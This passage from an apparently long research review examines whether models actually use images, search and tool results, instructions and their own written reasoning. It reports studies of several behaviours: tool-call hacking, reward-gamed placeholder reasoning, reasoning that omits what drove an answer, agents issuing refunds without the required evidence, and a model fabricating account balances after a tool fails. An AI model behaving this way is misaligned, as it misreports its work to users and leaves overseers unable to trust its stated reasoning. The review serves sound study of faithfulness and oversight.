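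When a user asked for the check in a separate message, the same model scored 85.4%. It could still read the new image after reasoning at length, but writing in its own reasoning that it would look again did not make it do so. Models trained to reason at length did worse than ordinary versions. The reasoning version of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL lost 48.3 points, while the ordinary version lost 17.9.

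The test is artificial, because images do not normally change while a model is thinking, and the researchers themselves inserted the promise to check the image. A model that relies on its earlier notes will usually be right. Even so, the results show that a sentence about checking the image is poor evidence that the model has checked it.

To counter visual forgetting, *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) showed models the image again at regular intervals, which raised accuracy by about 1.5% over ordinary reasoning. The paper calls this forgetting the fundamental cause holding back visual reasoning, but such a small gain suggests that other problems matter more on those benchmarks. *VIG* (2026) addresses the same problem by rewarding models for reasoning whose words depend on the image. This shortened the reasoning and improved the balance between accuracy and length in three sizes of Qwen3-VL.

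Min, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models*, trained a second model to find false statements about the image, then penalized the words in those statements during reinforcement learning. Compared with ordinary training, this raised a 3B model's scores by about 4% on visual search and 3% on mathematics and charts. They applied the penalty only to perception questions, so the improvement in mathematics suggests that some of the mathematics errors came from misreading the image.

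### What is known about larger models

The blind-training experiments described here used models with at most seven billion parameters. In both studies of Geometry3K, the share of the gain that needed no images was larger at 7B than at 3B. Two sizes from a single model family are too little evidence to extend this trend to models many times larger.

The reason for the increase is also unclear. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models produce more correct answers without the image, which gives them more to learn from. In their experiment, the 7B model did get more answers right without the image before training (9.7% against 7.6%). But in Ye and colleagues' tests, the untrained 7B model solved slightly fewer problems than the 3B model when given a gray canvas. Alternatively, the larger model may already read diagrams fairly well, so more of its remaining errors are in the calculations.

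Larger models still misread images after reinforcement learning. In *HopChain*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined a Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters after ordinary training on image questions. Annotators sorted a sample of its wrong answers by cause, and perception errors were the largest group. The researchers then added questions that require the model to look at the image several times, with each step depending on what it found in the previous one. Scores improved on 20 of 24 benchmarks, both for this model and for one with 35 billion parameters.

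The structure of the questions mattered, not just their number. The 35-billion-parameter model averaged 64.3 on five benchmarks when the researchers shortened the questions to a single step, compared with 70.4 with the full questions. This suggests that even large models still had something to learn about looking after training on ordinary image questions. But without a run that withheld the images, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from them.

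Tests of commercial models show that some do much worse when a problem is drawn instead of written, but they don't show why. Xiang and colleagues gave their four versions of each problem to leading models in spring 2026. GPT-5.4 fell from 67.4% on the text-only version to 53.0% on the fully drawn one, and Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 74.0% to 46.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 4.5 points. On average, scores fell most when the values moved from the text to the diagram. In contrast, 100 high-school students scored about the same on both versions, at 54% and 56%.

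These scores show that most of the models were better at using facts given in words than the same facts given in a drawing, but not whether training on images had narrowed that difference or left it unchanged. To find out, a developer would have to train a second copy of a large model with the images blanked out.

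## Do agents act on what their searches and tools return?

An agent can run a search, receive a relevant page and answer correctly without using it. Suppose a model has memorized that a film's director was born in Wellington. It searches for the birthplace, gets a page that names Wellington, and answers Wellington. It would have given the same answer without searching, but an outcome reward still gives it full credit.

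### Searching to confirm an answer

Most open search agents are trained by reinforcement learning on questions with known answers. The agent writes its reasoning and a query, a search engine returns a few passages, and the agent either searches again or answers. A program scores the final answer, and often the format of the queries too. It does not check how the agent used the passages, so an agent that reasons from its prior beliefs, as in the example, can still score well.

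In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) call the general problem tool-call hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward by calling tools in the right format and answering correctly, while its reasoning and actions do not depend on what the tools return. They suggest two signs of it. One is that the agent comes to use a narrower set of its tools, as an agent called DeepResearcher did when they trained it. This does not show whether the agent used the results, and it may have good reason to prefer one tool. The other sign is that, in a counterfactual-input test, the agent's reasoning and answer stay the same when the meaning of the results changes.

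Ma and colleagues apply the term only to tools that retrieve information. They argue that the output of a calculator or a code interpreter usually becomes the answer, so failures are easy to see. But models sometimes reject the output of these tools too. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) reports an audit of more than 32,000 cases in which models used tools on mathematics problems. The model's reasoning contradicted the tool's output in 40% to 60% of the wrong answers, and the model followed its own reasoning in over half of the conflicts.

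Outcome rewards can also produce agents that search badly or not at all. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) describes agents that answer from memory when the question needs current information, repeat the same query, or send blank ones.

It is easier to make an agent search than to make it use what it finds. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a training recipe for an open model, tries to discourage answering from memory in two ways. It discards every training question that the model answers correctly without tools in any of eight attempts, about a quarter of the total. It also rewards the agent only if it has made at least two successful tool calls. The paper acknowledges that this rule checks only that the calls ran, so an agent could still make two incidental searches and answer from memory.

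### Scoring a step with the search results hidden

Guo and colleagues instead turn their comparison of an agent's next step with and without access to its search results into a reward. Let *a* be the step, made up of *m* tokens of reasoning and, if the agent needs one, a new query. Let *h* be everything that came before the results, and *E* the results. The step's score is the difference between its two log-probabilities, averaged over its tokens:

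score = (1/m) × [log p(a | h, E) − log p(a | h, E blocked)]

The method blocks access by setting the attention from the step's tokens to the results to zero in every layer. The results stay in the text, so its length and the positions of its tokens don't change. The method only recalculates the probability of words the agent has already written, so the agent does not have to write the step again. The method made each training step 5% to 9% slower.

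Suppose the agent's next step has 20 tokens, and its log-probability is −10 with the results visible and −30 with them blocked. The score is the difference divided by the number of tokens, or (−10 + 30)/20 = 1, which means each token was on average about 2.7 times as probable with the results visible. If the agent already knew the information in the results, the log-probabilities might be −10 and −12. The score would then be 0.1, and each token would be on average about 10% more probable with the results visible.

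Guo and colleagues call this score the evidence-access log-likelihood ratio. If we average it over the steps the agent might write, without dividing by *m*, we get the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's behavior with and without the results. The score therefore measures evidence reliance, like the persuasion score from Du and colleagues, but for a step instead of an answer.

The full method, Contextual Information Policy Optimization (CIPO), combines this score with a reward for the final answer. It compares each score with those from other attempts at the same question. Each turn then receives credit for its own evidence score, the scores of later turns, and the final answer.

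Under the published formulas, the score for using a set of results goes to the turn that requested them and to earlier turns, but not to the turn that used them. If the code follows the formulas, training directly rewards the agent for making searches whose results will influence it, and only indirectly for reading those results closely.

### How much prior-driven reasoning remained

Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 each agent's reasoning, search results and answer, and had it judge whether the conclusion came mainly from the results or from the agent's own knowledge. They counted the second kind as prior-driven. GPT-5.5 rated 58.1% of the CIPO agent's attempts as prior-driven, compared with 70.1% for an agent trained with a rival method called IGPO. Among correct answers, the shares were 29.8% for CIPO and 40.6% for IGPO.

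These figures compare two trained agents, not one agent before and after training. The paper also tracks both agents during training, using a separate set of questions, and the prior-driven share rose under IGPO and fell under CIPO. IGPO rewards each turn for making the right answer more probable, so the increase under IGPO suggests that rewarding progress toward the answer does not prevent the problem. There is no matching curve for an agent trained on final answers alone.

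A judge that reads the agent's text can also be wrong about what influenced the agent. An agent might cite a page for an answer it had memorized, or use a page without mentioning it. The result is still some evidence because the judge used a different method from the one that supplied the training reward.

CIPO also answered questions more accurately. Across seven question-answering benchmarks, the seven-billion-parameter version had an average F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the reference answer) of 0.504, compared with 0.457 for IGPO and 0.429 for an agent that Guo and colleagues trained with ordinary GRPO.

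### Sensitivity to good and bad evidence

The evidence score rises when a step depends on the search results, even if those results are irrelevant or false. Guo and colleagues tested this by training agents with each reward alone and with both. They then checked how often the agents' reasoning relied on passages that supported the right answer and how often on irrelevant ones. The table shows the results for the seven-billion-parameter model.

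| Reward | Relied on supporting passages | Relied on irrelevant passages | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 21.9% | 11.3% | 0.372 |
| Evidence score only | 48.5% | 28.9% | 0.430 |
| Both | 60.7% | 9.1% | 0.504 |

The evidence score alone more than doubled the use of both supporting and irrelevant passages. Adding the reward for correct answers removed the increase for irrelevant passages but kept it for supporting ones. The first row probably makes the improvement look too large, because its F1 scores are identical to those the paper lists for Search-R1, an earlier agent. Compared with the researchers' own GRPO agent, the gain in F1 is 0.075 rather than 0.132.

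The reward for correct answers can discourage an agent from relying on misleading text only if such text leads to wrong answers during training. If the training documents are mostly accurate, trusting them will rarely reduce the agent's reward, and it may still trust a false page after training. An agent could also raise its evidence score by copying phrases from the results, since copied words are much more probable when their source is visible.

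Ma and colleagues' remedy for tool-call hacking has a similar weakness. Their agent must state whether each set of results was helpful. If it says yes, the training program replaces the passages it cited with unrelated text and rewards the agent if this makes it less likely to say yes. If it says no, the program inserts a passage another model wrote to look relevant and rewards the agent if this makes it more likely to say yes. The inserted passage need not be true, so this part of the reward teaches the agent to judge whether text is relevant, but not whether it is reliable.

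### Crediting the right searches

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models*, reward searches for finding useful documents. After each search, they give a frozen copy of the model only the question and the documents found so far, and measure the probability it assigns to the right answer. A search earns credit if its documents, together with those from later searches, raise that probability. They leave out the agent's reasoning so that the agent cannot earn credit by hinting at the answer.

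This helps most when all of an agent's attempts at a question fail, because the agent then learns nothing from an outcome reward. The new credit distinguished between attempts in more than 97% of these cases. It raised the share of exactly correct answers by 1.03 percentage points for a model with three billion parameters and 4.80 points for one with seven billion, compared with training on final answers alone.

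But the method rewards an agent for finding good documents, not for using them. If a search returns a page with the right answer and the agent then gives a wrong one from memory, the agent still gets the reward for the search. Only the outcome reward depends on the final answer.

Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Search-G1*, address a different problem. A reward for relying on search results could encourage an agent to look up things it already knows. They therefore estimate two quantities from the model's internal activity. The first, *b*, is the chance that the model could have answered without searching. The other, *d*, is the chance that its answer would change if the results were deleted. The rewards for correct answers are

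with a search: 1 + λ × d × (1 − b) − cost of repeated searches

without a search: 1 + α × b

where λ and α are fixed weights. The bonus for using results is large only when the answer depended on them and the model needed them. When the researchers removed the factor 1 − b, the three-billion-parameter agent made more searches on a set of multi-step questions (3.12 per question instead of 2.81) and answered fewer of them correctly.

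The estimates come from small classifiers, which the researchers train by deleting results and withholding search on a few hundred questions. They have to refit the classifiers as the agent changes. Without refitting, the classifier that estimates *d* did little better than chance after 150 updates.

### Does training on final answers make agents ignore results?

Cheng and colleagues also provide one of the few direct comparisons of agents before and after training. They took questions that an agent had answered correctly after searching, replaced the fact in the retrieved text that gave the answer, and counted how often the agent kept its original answer. The prompted agent in the table had no search training. Natural Questions contains questions people typed into Google, and 2WikiMultiHopQA contains ones that require several facts.

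| Agent | Natural Questions, 3B | Natural Questions, 7B | 2WikiMultiHopQA, 3B | 2WikiMultiHopQA, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | 6.9% | 6.1% | 8.5% | 7.9% |
| Trained on final answers (Search-R1) | 4.9% | 4.6% | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| Search-G1 | 3.4% | 2.8% | 3.1% | 2.6% |

Training on final answers made agents keep the old answer less often, probably because these small models could answer few of the questions on their own. Without search, the 3B model answered only 14% of Natural Questions correctly, so using the search results was usually the best way to earn a reward. A larger model that could already answer most of the training questions would gain less from using the results.

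The comparison is limited because each agent was tested only on questions it had answered correctly, so the question sets differ. The researchers' version of Search-R1 also received a bonus for answering without a search. When human judges checked a shared set of 600 questions, Search-G1 gave correct and well-supported answers 36.0% of the time, about the same as an agent trained with GPT-5 judging its evidence (35.5%).

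These low rates can be consistent with the high share of prior-driven reasoning that Guo and colleagues found, because an agent can form a guess, search to check it, and still change its answer when the results disagree. A judge might call the agent's reasoning prior-driven when the results agree with its guess, even though the agent would pass a test with an altered fact. Searching to confirm a guess is a problem only if the agent keeps the guess when the results contradict it.

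Training on final answers did more damage when the evidence was missing. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) removed from the search index every passage that could answer a question, and told the agent that it could decline to answer. A 7B Qwen model declined 47% of the time before training. After training with a reward for exactly correct answers, it declined 3% to 14% of the time, and most of the drop came within 100 training steps.

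The reward explains the change. It gives zero both for a wrong answer and for declining, so any guess with a chance of being right is worth making. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs λ points, a right one earns 1 and declining earns 0. If the agent is right with probability *p*, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average. This is positive only when

p > λ / (1 + λ)

With a penalty of half a point, the agent should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds one third.

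The fall in refusals does not prove that the agent became less sensitive to its evidence. All the models in the study declined only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was present, so most of the original refusals were not a response to missing evidence. Training mainly removed a general willingness to decline.

Yang and colleagues also added eight reworded copies of a false claim to the index while leaving the true source in place. This changed 61% of the original model's correct answers and 66% of those given by Search-R1, which was built from the same model. The agents mostly followed the text they had found, and their main weakness was that they stopped searching too early. They adopted the false claim 25% to 34% of the time when they had retrieved the true source and 70% to 85% of the time when they had not.

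### Acting without the decisive record

Ignoring evidence can do more harm when an agent issues refunds or changes records than when it answers questions. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, built 656 simulated tasks of this kind. In one, before refunding a duplicate charge, the agent should confirm that the charge is a duplicate, that it qualifies for a refund and that the amount is right. A program checks the tool calls to see whether the agent established each fact before acting.

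The researchers ran models from five companies, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each in two harnesses (the software that passes tool calls and results between a model and its environment). In tasks that called for a single action, 37% to 67% of the agents that acted did so before they had gathered the required evidence. Agents that had gathered it nearly always acted correctly. The researchers tested finished agents and did not train any, so their results cannot show whether fine-tuning caused the failures.

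The agents often recognized the right decision when someone else had collected the facts. In one comparison, three agents were at least 95% accurate at judging whether a proposed action was justified. When they had to investigate and act in the same cases themselves, they succeeded at most 52% of the time.

Lin and colleagues tested how much the evidence mattered to agents based on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash by making one decisive record unavailable in 43 cases. The agents still acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of these cases, 37.2 to 45.2 percentage points less often than when they could read the record. In 22 of the cases, the researchers also changed the record so that it ruled the action out, which reduced the rate of action by 54.5 to 70.0 points.

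The agents took some account of the record, since an agent that ignored it completely would have acted equally often in every version. They responded more strongly when the record contradicted the action than when it was missing, although the two tests used different sets of cases. Their mistake was to treat a missing record as weak evidence against acting, when the task required them to find the record before acting.

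In 65 of the 66 cases in which an agent acted without the record, the agent called the tool that should have supplied the record. But it may not have seen that the record was missing before it acted, so the researchers collected the tool responses and showed them to the agent. The table shows how many of the 43 cases still ended with the agent acting.

| Agent | Record missing | Tool responses shown together | User says the record was checked |
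|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 23 | 18 | 6 |
| GLM | 20 | 14 | 10 |
| Qwen | 23 | 13 | 6 |

Showing the responses reduced the number of actions for all three agents, but only Qwen's change was clearly larger than chance. A user's assurance that the record had been checked and was satisfactory made the agents much less likely to act (last column), even though it was meant to encourage them. The assurance may have drawn attention to the missing record, or the agents may have found it suspicious. A general warning that missing evidence does not mean an action is safe had no clear effect.

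### Inventing values after a tool fails

A tool can also return a response that contains no usable answer. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested what models do then. The researchers asked for facts that only a tool could supply, such as the balance of a fictional bank account, forced the model to call the tool, and made the call fail. Most of their tests used one finished model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

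When the prompt resembled those that companies use and told the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned, 14.1% of responses were dishonest. All but one of these stated a value the tool had not supplied. The other declined to answer but gave a false reason. The rate of dishonest responses depended mainly on how the tool failed.

| What the tool returned | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
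| "Success", with the value redacted | 45.3% |
| "Success", with a garbled value | 23.3% |
| "Success", with outdated or unavailable data | 18.6% |
| "Success", with the needed field missing | 14.0% |
| "Success", with no data | 8.1% |
| "Success", with the response cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| An explicit error or timeout | 0.0% |

The effect resembles the mirages described earlier, in which a line stating that an image was attached made models more likely to describe one. In both cases, the software around the model indicated that it had delivered something, and the model responded as if that were true.

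The researchers counted a response as fabrication whether it invented a value or passed on the damaged one, for example by giving "[REDACTED]" as the account balance. A model that passes on the damaged value treats the tool's output as an answer when it isn't one, while a model that makes up a balance of $4,182.30 produces a value from the question alone. The published rates combine these two errors, so the 45.3% figure does not show how often the model invented a value.

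The dishonest rate was still 10.2% without the instruction to rely on the tool, so that instruction was not the main cause. The rate was 24.7% under the standard prompt of CrewAI, a popular framework for building agents. The researchers examined the prompts of nine frameworks, and none included instructions for what to do when a tool failed.

Adding an instruction to write a line stating whether the retrieval had succeeded or failed before answering reduced the rate from 14.1% to 0.9%. Asking the model to verify the result without giving it a way to report failure reduced the rate only to 6.5%. The model could therefore usually recognize a useless response when the prompt required it to check and gave it an alternative to answering.

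Another Gemini model labelled most of the responses, and one person checked a sample of only 30. The three other models tested showed the same general pattern, with higher rates in the smaller ones.

### Choosing the wrong copy of a result

An agent can also do the right calculation and then answer from the wrong file. Zhang, Chundur and colleagues studied this in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026), using PHREEQC, a program that simulates chemical reactions in water. They gave finished agents 158 multiple-choice questions that required setting up a simulation and reporting a result. The simulator always gives the same output for the same input, so the researchers could rerun all 11,007 simulations and check what each agent had calculated.

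The simulator's reports can be very long. In one condition, the agents received the report directly in their input. In another, they received a table of contents and had to open the sections they wanted. With the table of contents, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 left the report unopened 42% to 60% of the time. Instead, they usually read a smaller file that they had told the simulator to produce, which gave the same results with more digits.

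In one case, the report gave a pH of 2.751, which was one of the answer options. The agent's own file gave 2.75065, which GPT-5.1 truncated instead of rounding, so it chose 2.750.

GPT-5.2 calculated the right value in about the same share of runs in both conditions, 65.0% with the full report and 62.5% with the table of contents. But when it saw that value, it gave the right answer 95.3% of the time with the full report and only 82.4% with the table of contents. To confirm the cause, the researchers stopped GPT-5.2 after a simulation and continued from the same point in both conditions. Its accuracy was 71.2% with the full report and 61.8% with the table of contents.

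The agents used their own files, which were valid evidence from the same simulation as the report but were easier to misread. This failure is different from answering from memory, because the agents needed the simulator's output, and no model scored above 46.2% without it.

Telling the agents to round correctly did not help, but when they were told to take the value from the official report, they answered correctly about 99% of the time that they saw the right value. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely made the truncation error, even though it often read its own files. GPT-5.4 skipped the report in 42% of runs, but its final score did not clearly drop, because it also set up the simulation correctly more often when it had the table of contents.

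### Robots that ignore their instructions

Vision-language-action models control robots by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers usually fine-tune them to imitate recorded demonstrations. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten finished models on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks.

One of the models, OpenVLA-OFT, normally succeeded 97.1% of the time. When the researchers left its instruction blank, its success rate barely changed on tasks that involve picking up a particular object, but fell substantially on longer, multi-stage tasks. The researchers also kept the scene the same but changed the instruction and the goal, for example by asking for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup. Success then fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task.

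In the terms used so far, the instruction is closer to the question than to the evidence. The robot ignores what it has been asked and acts on what it sees. But training permits this for the same reason that it permits a model to ignore an image. *APT* (2026) shows that ignoring the instruction can raise the best achievable loss by no more than the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the scene is known:

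I(action; instruction | scene) ≤ H(instruction | scene)

If every training scene comes with only one instruction, the right-hand side of the inequality is zero, and a model can ignore the words without doing any worse in training. The paper argues that training tends toward the simpler solution, which uses only the images. The inequality shows only that this solution does little worse than one that also uses the words.

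Two other studies support the explanation. *LangForce* (2026) trained a robot model without instructions, the counterpart of blind training on images. It succeeded on 44.6% of 24 kitchen tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model trained with instructions. This comparison shows how much the training data required the model to use instructions, which tests of finished robots cannot show. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) removed the instructions at test time, and all the models it evaluated still performed well on LIBERO. They mostly went for the object that the training task had used in that scene.

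The robots did need their cameras, since success fell almost to zero when Fei and colleagues replaced all the images with black ones. But success also fell sharply when they moved the target object, which suggests that some models had learned where the object usually was instead of how to find it. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes a shortcut that could cause this failure, in which the instruction triggers a familiar movement regardless of where the object is. The same robot could therefore ignore its instruction in one test and rely on it too heavily in another.

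Research on imitation learning has long dealt with a related problem, causal confusion, in which a model learns to act on something that accompanies the right action but does not cause it. Past actions are a common example. In recordings of human driving, a car that is braking is usually still braking a fraction of a second later. A model that is given its previous action can therefore predict most of the driver's actions by repeating it, without using the view of the road. It will score well on the recordings but fail when the driver needs to start or stop braking. The robots in LIBERO-Plus had learned a different shortcut, which was to choose actions based on the scene, but in both cases the demonstrations rarely included situations where the shortcut would fail.

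## Do models use the reasoning they write?

Most current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and this text is part of the evidence for the answer. Models need it to solve some problems. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ceiling of a Task* that a language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, which limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence. When the model writes down an intermediate result and reads it back, it can continue a long calculation with another pass through the layers.

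A search result may contradict the answer a model would have given without it, but the model's own chain of thought seldom does, because it comes from the same question and the same stored knowledge as that answer. To find out whether the model used its written reasoning or answered directly from stored knowledge, researchers have to cut or alter the reasoning.

### Unused reasoning and omissions

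A model's written reasoning can mislead a reader in two ways. The answer may not depend on the reasoning at all, or the reasoning may omit something that influenced the answer.

Suppose an exam question comes with a stray note that gives the answer as C. A model might take C from the note and then write a derivation that has no effect on its answer, which makes the derivation unused reasoning. The note might instead lead the model to write a derivation that reaches C but never mentions the note, which is an omission. Tests that cut or alter the derivation can miss an omission, because the answer does depend on the derivation.

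A model can also accurately state where its answer came from and still write reasoning that it doesn't use. For example, it might write "I remember this problem, and the answer is 12" and then add a page of algebra that doesn't affect the answer.

The two failures therefore need different tests. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tests for omissions. In such tests, researchers include a hint about the answer in the question and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. The next section covers tests for unused reasoning.

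### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the text

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested a chat model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one question, 30% of a fictional people own a television, 24% of those owners have at least four, and the model has to say what share of the whole people have at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and chose 7.2%. The researchers altered reasoning like this in four ways:

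- In the truncation test, they cut the text after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. If the answer stayed the same, the model did not need the rest.
- In the inserted-mistake test, they changed one sentence and let the model continue from there. When they changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6% and chose a different option, 4.67%.
- In the filler test, they replaced the reasoning with rows of dots. If the dots had helped as much as the words, the benefit would have come from the extra computation.
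- In the paraphrase test, they reworded the beginning of the text and had the model write the rest again. If accuracy had dropped, the original wording might have carried information that a human reader would not notice.

The dots did not raise accuracy and rewording made little difference, so this model seems to have benefited from the content of the text. Its answers depended on the text much more in some subjects than in others. The reasoning changed more than 60% of its answers to algebra problems, but less than 10% of its answers on three sets of school science questions. Without reasoning, the model scored 28% on the algebra and between 82% and 96% on the science, so reasoning was much less necessary in science.

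A model's answers can depend on its written reasoning even when that reasoning barely improves their accuracy. On a set of logic questions, the reasoning influenced the answers more than on any other set except algebra, but it raised accuracy by only one percentage point.

Truncation shows whether a model needs the rest of its text, but a model that doesn't need the text might still use it. For example, a model might be able to finish an argument by itself and still follow a faulty one in its input. On all eight question sets, inserted mistakes affected the answers more than truncation did. Some of that difference may be chance, because the model wrote new text after each mistake.

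*On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju, 2024) applied the truncation, filler and paraphrase tests to models before and after supervised fine-tuning. The training sets covered medicine, common sense and mathematics, and only the mathematics examples included any reasoning. After training on one of the medical sets or on the common-sense set, Llama-3-8B-Instruct depended less on its reasoning and more often gave the same answer when the researchers cut that reasoning short. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed little. But many of GPT-4's reasoning steps already had little influence on its answers before fine-tuning, so there was less influence for fine-tuning to reduce.

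Training on answers alone gives a model practice at answering without reasoning, which could explain the decline in Llama. But Llama's reasoning also got worse. Asked about a man with a painful eye, the fine-tuned model wrote almost the same sentence about pain and blurry vision in step after step. Ignoring such text would not make a model's answers worse, so the results do not show whether Llama had also become less likely to use good reasoning.

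### Causal importance and sufficiency

In their 2026 study of outcome rewards, Yu and colleagues turned the truncation test into a score, which they call the causal importance of reasoning. Suppose a model writes T tokens of reasoning and then gives an answer. Let p_k be the probability of that answer when the researchers cut the reasoning after token k, and p_T the probability with the whole text. The score is

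causal importance = (1/T) × Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

where the sum runs from k = 1 to T. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are. If H(p) is the entropy of an event with probability p, then

JS(p, r) = H((p + r)/2) − (H(p) + H(r))/2

In bits, this is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and can't exceed 1.

If the answer to a four-token text has the same probability after every token, every divergence is 0 and so is the score. If the probabilities are instead 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.95, each of the first three diverges from the last by 0.971 − (0.811 + 0.286)/2 = 0.42 bits. The fourth divergence is 0, so the score is the average, 3 × 0.42/4, or about 0.32 bits.

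The score also depends on how early the model settles on its answer. If the probabilities were 0.25, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.95, the score would be only 0.11 bits, even though the text raised the probability by just as much. A low score can mean that the model ignored its reasoning, or that it reached its answer early and kept writing.

The researchers' other score, the sufficiency of reasoning, measures whether someone else could get the answer from the reasoning. They delete the answer from the reasoning and give the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. The reasoning scores 1 if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. The standard is lenient because reasoning can pass with missing steps or a wrong answer. A model can also write clear reasoning that it doesn't use, or depend on reasoning that nobody else can follow, so neither score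 can replace the other.

### What outcome rewards did to reasoning

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle and problem, rewarding only the final answer. Causal importance fell on 19 of the tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. Each score held steady or rose on the rest, so outcome rewards do not consistently damage or improve reasoning. By the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Both scores rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

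After training, the model tended to use its reasoning on the same tasks as before. In geometry, it learned to write out slopes and line equations that led to the answer. When it had to rotate and crop grids of numbers, its accuracy could improve while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan. A Llama model trained in the same way ended up writing only "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from its instructions, before its answers to one kind of number puzzle. A reward based only on the final answer reinforces such text whenever that answer is right.

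To find out whether the reasoning had helped, the researchers trained a second set of models to answer immediately. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, these models did better than the ones that reasoned, by about 5 percentage points on average. On tasks where at least one score was high, the models that reasoned did better by 18 points. If the low scores came from models that reached their answers early in useful reasoning, removing the reasoning should have lowered accuracy, so this is probably not the explanation.

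The 50-point mark describes these 40 tasks and is not a general threshold. On hard competition mathematics, accuracy rose by 45 points, from 11% to 56%, while causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. The model probably had few ways to improve on these problems without reasoning better. Model size may also matter. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model generally wrote clearer reasoning after training, but on some tasks its answers still barely depended on that reasoning. The study included no larger models.

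### When the answer settles

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) gave three models with 14 to 26 billion parameters questions in mathematics, logic and science, and looked for the point in the text at which each answer settled. They kept only the cases in which reasoning had made a difference, so their results don't show how often reasoning is unnecessary from the start.

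The researchers cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and measured its confidence in its answer. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. On one set of mathematics problems, that jump was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest. Google's Gemma 4 model often reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

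Before the boundary, the reasoning often affected the answer. In a good share of cases, gpt-oss-20b was confident in one answer and later replaced it with another. After the boundary, the answer hardly ever changed, even when the model wrote that it was checking its work. Shi and colleagues' models likewise wrote that they would look at an image again and then mostly failed to detect that it had changed.

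These later passages may still be real checks, since a check that finds no mistake leaves the answer unchanged. Scalena and colleagues altered half of the numbers that gpt-oss-20b had written after the boundary, each by at most 5, and 28% of its answers changed. The later text therefore still affected the model's answers, even though the model could have answered without it. Altering half of the numbers before the boundary changed 73% of the answers, but the two results are not directly comparable. In the second test the model saw only the altered part, while in the first it also had the intact text from before the boundary.

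The researchers also trained a small classifier to recognize the boundary from the model's internal activity. Stopping there shortened the reasoning by up to 55%, with little loss of accuracy.

### Training models to use their reasoning

Yu and colleagues suspected that their model ignored its reasoning on some tasks because it could not write useful reasoning for them. They chose eight tasks on which both scores had ended near zero. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on the reasoning, but not the final answers, in worked solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o3-mini. The table gives approximate scores after reinforcement learning.

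| Worked solutions used first | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose, from about 30% without worked solutions to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. The solutions may therefore have taught the model a step-by-step method for the tasks, which would make it more likely to use the steps it writes.

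The researchers also tried a method that needs no worked solutions. They added one of the two scores to the reward during reinforcement learning:

reward = score for the final answer + weight × (causal importance or sufficiency)

A weight of 1 worked best. Rewarding either score generally raised both, and the model finished about as accurate as one trained on final answers alone. In three more runs that rewarded causal importance, the models learned more slowly at first but reached similar accuracy. The extra reward contains no information about the right answer, so it did not reliably help on tasks that the model could hardly solve at first.

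A model might earn these rewards in unintended ways. It could raise its sufficiency score by copying the question into its reasoning, but the improvement remained when the researchers removed restatements of the question and scored the texts again. A model could also raise its causal importance score by answering badly whenever its reasoning is cut short. The trained model's reasoning contained more concrete steps and calculations, which suggests that the text really improved but does not prove that the model needed those steps.

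A safer check is to train for one test and measure the result with another. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with three models of four to eight billion parameters in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. For each question, they had the model write several pieces of reasoning and scored each piece with one test. They then trained the model on the highest-scoring piece, in some runs also contrasting it with the lowest-scoring one.

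The four tests were versions of those from Lanham and colleagues. Training for one test improved the score on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions. If training had no consistent effect on the other tests, about 36 of each 72 would have improved. Training for the inserted-mistake test lowered the paraphrase score in 8 of 12 cases. A model does well on the inserted-mistake test when its answer changes with the text, but on the paraphrase test when its answer stays the same, so a model that learned to react to every change would pass the first and fail the second.

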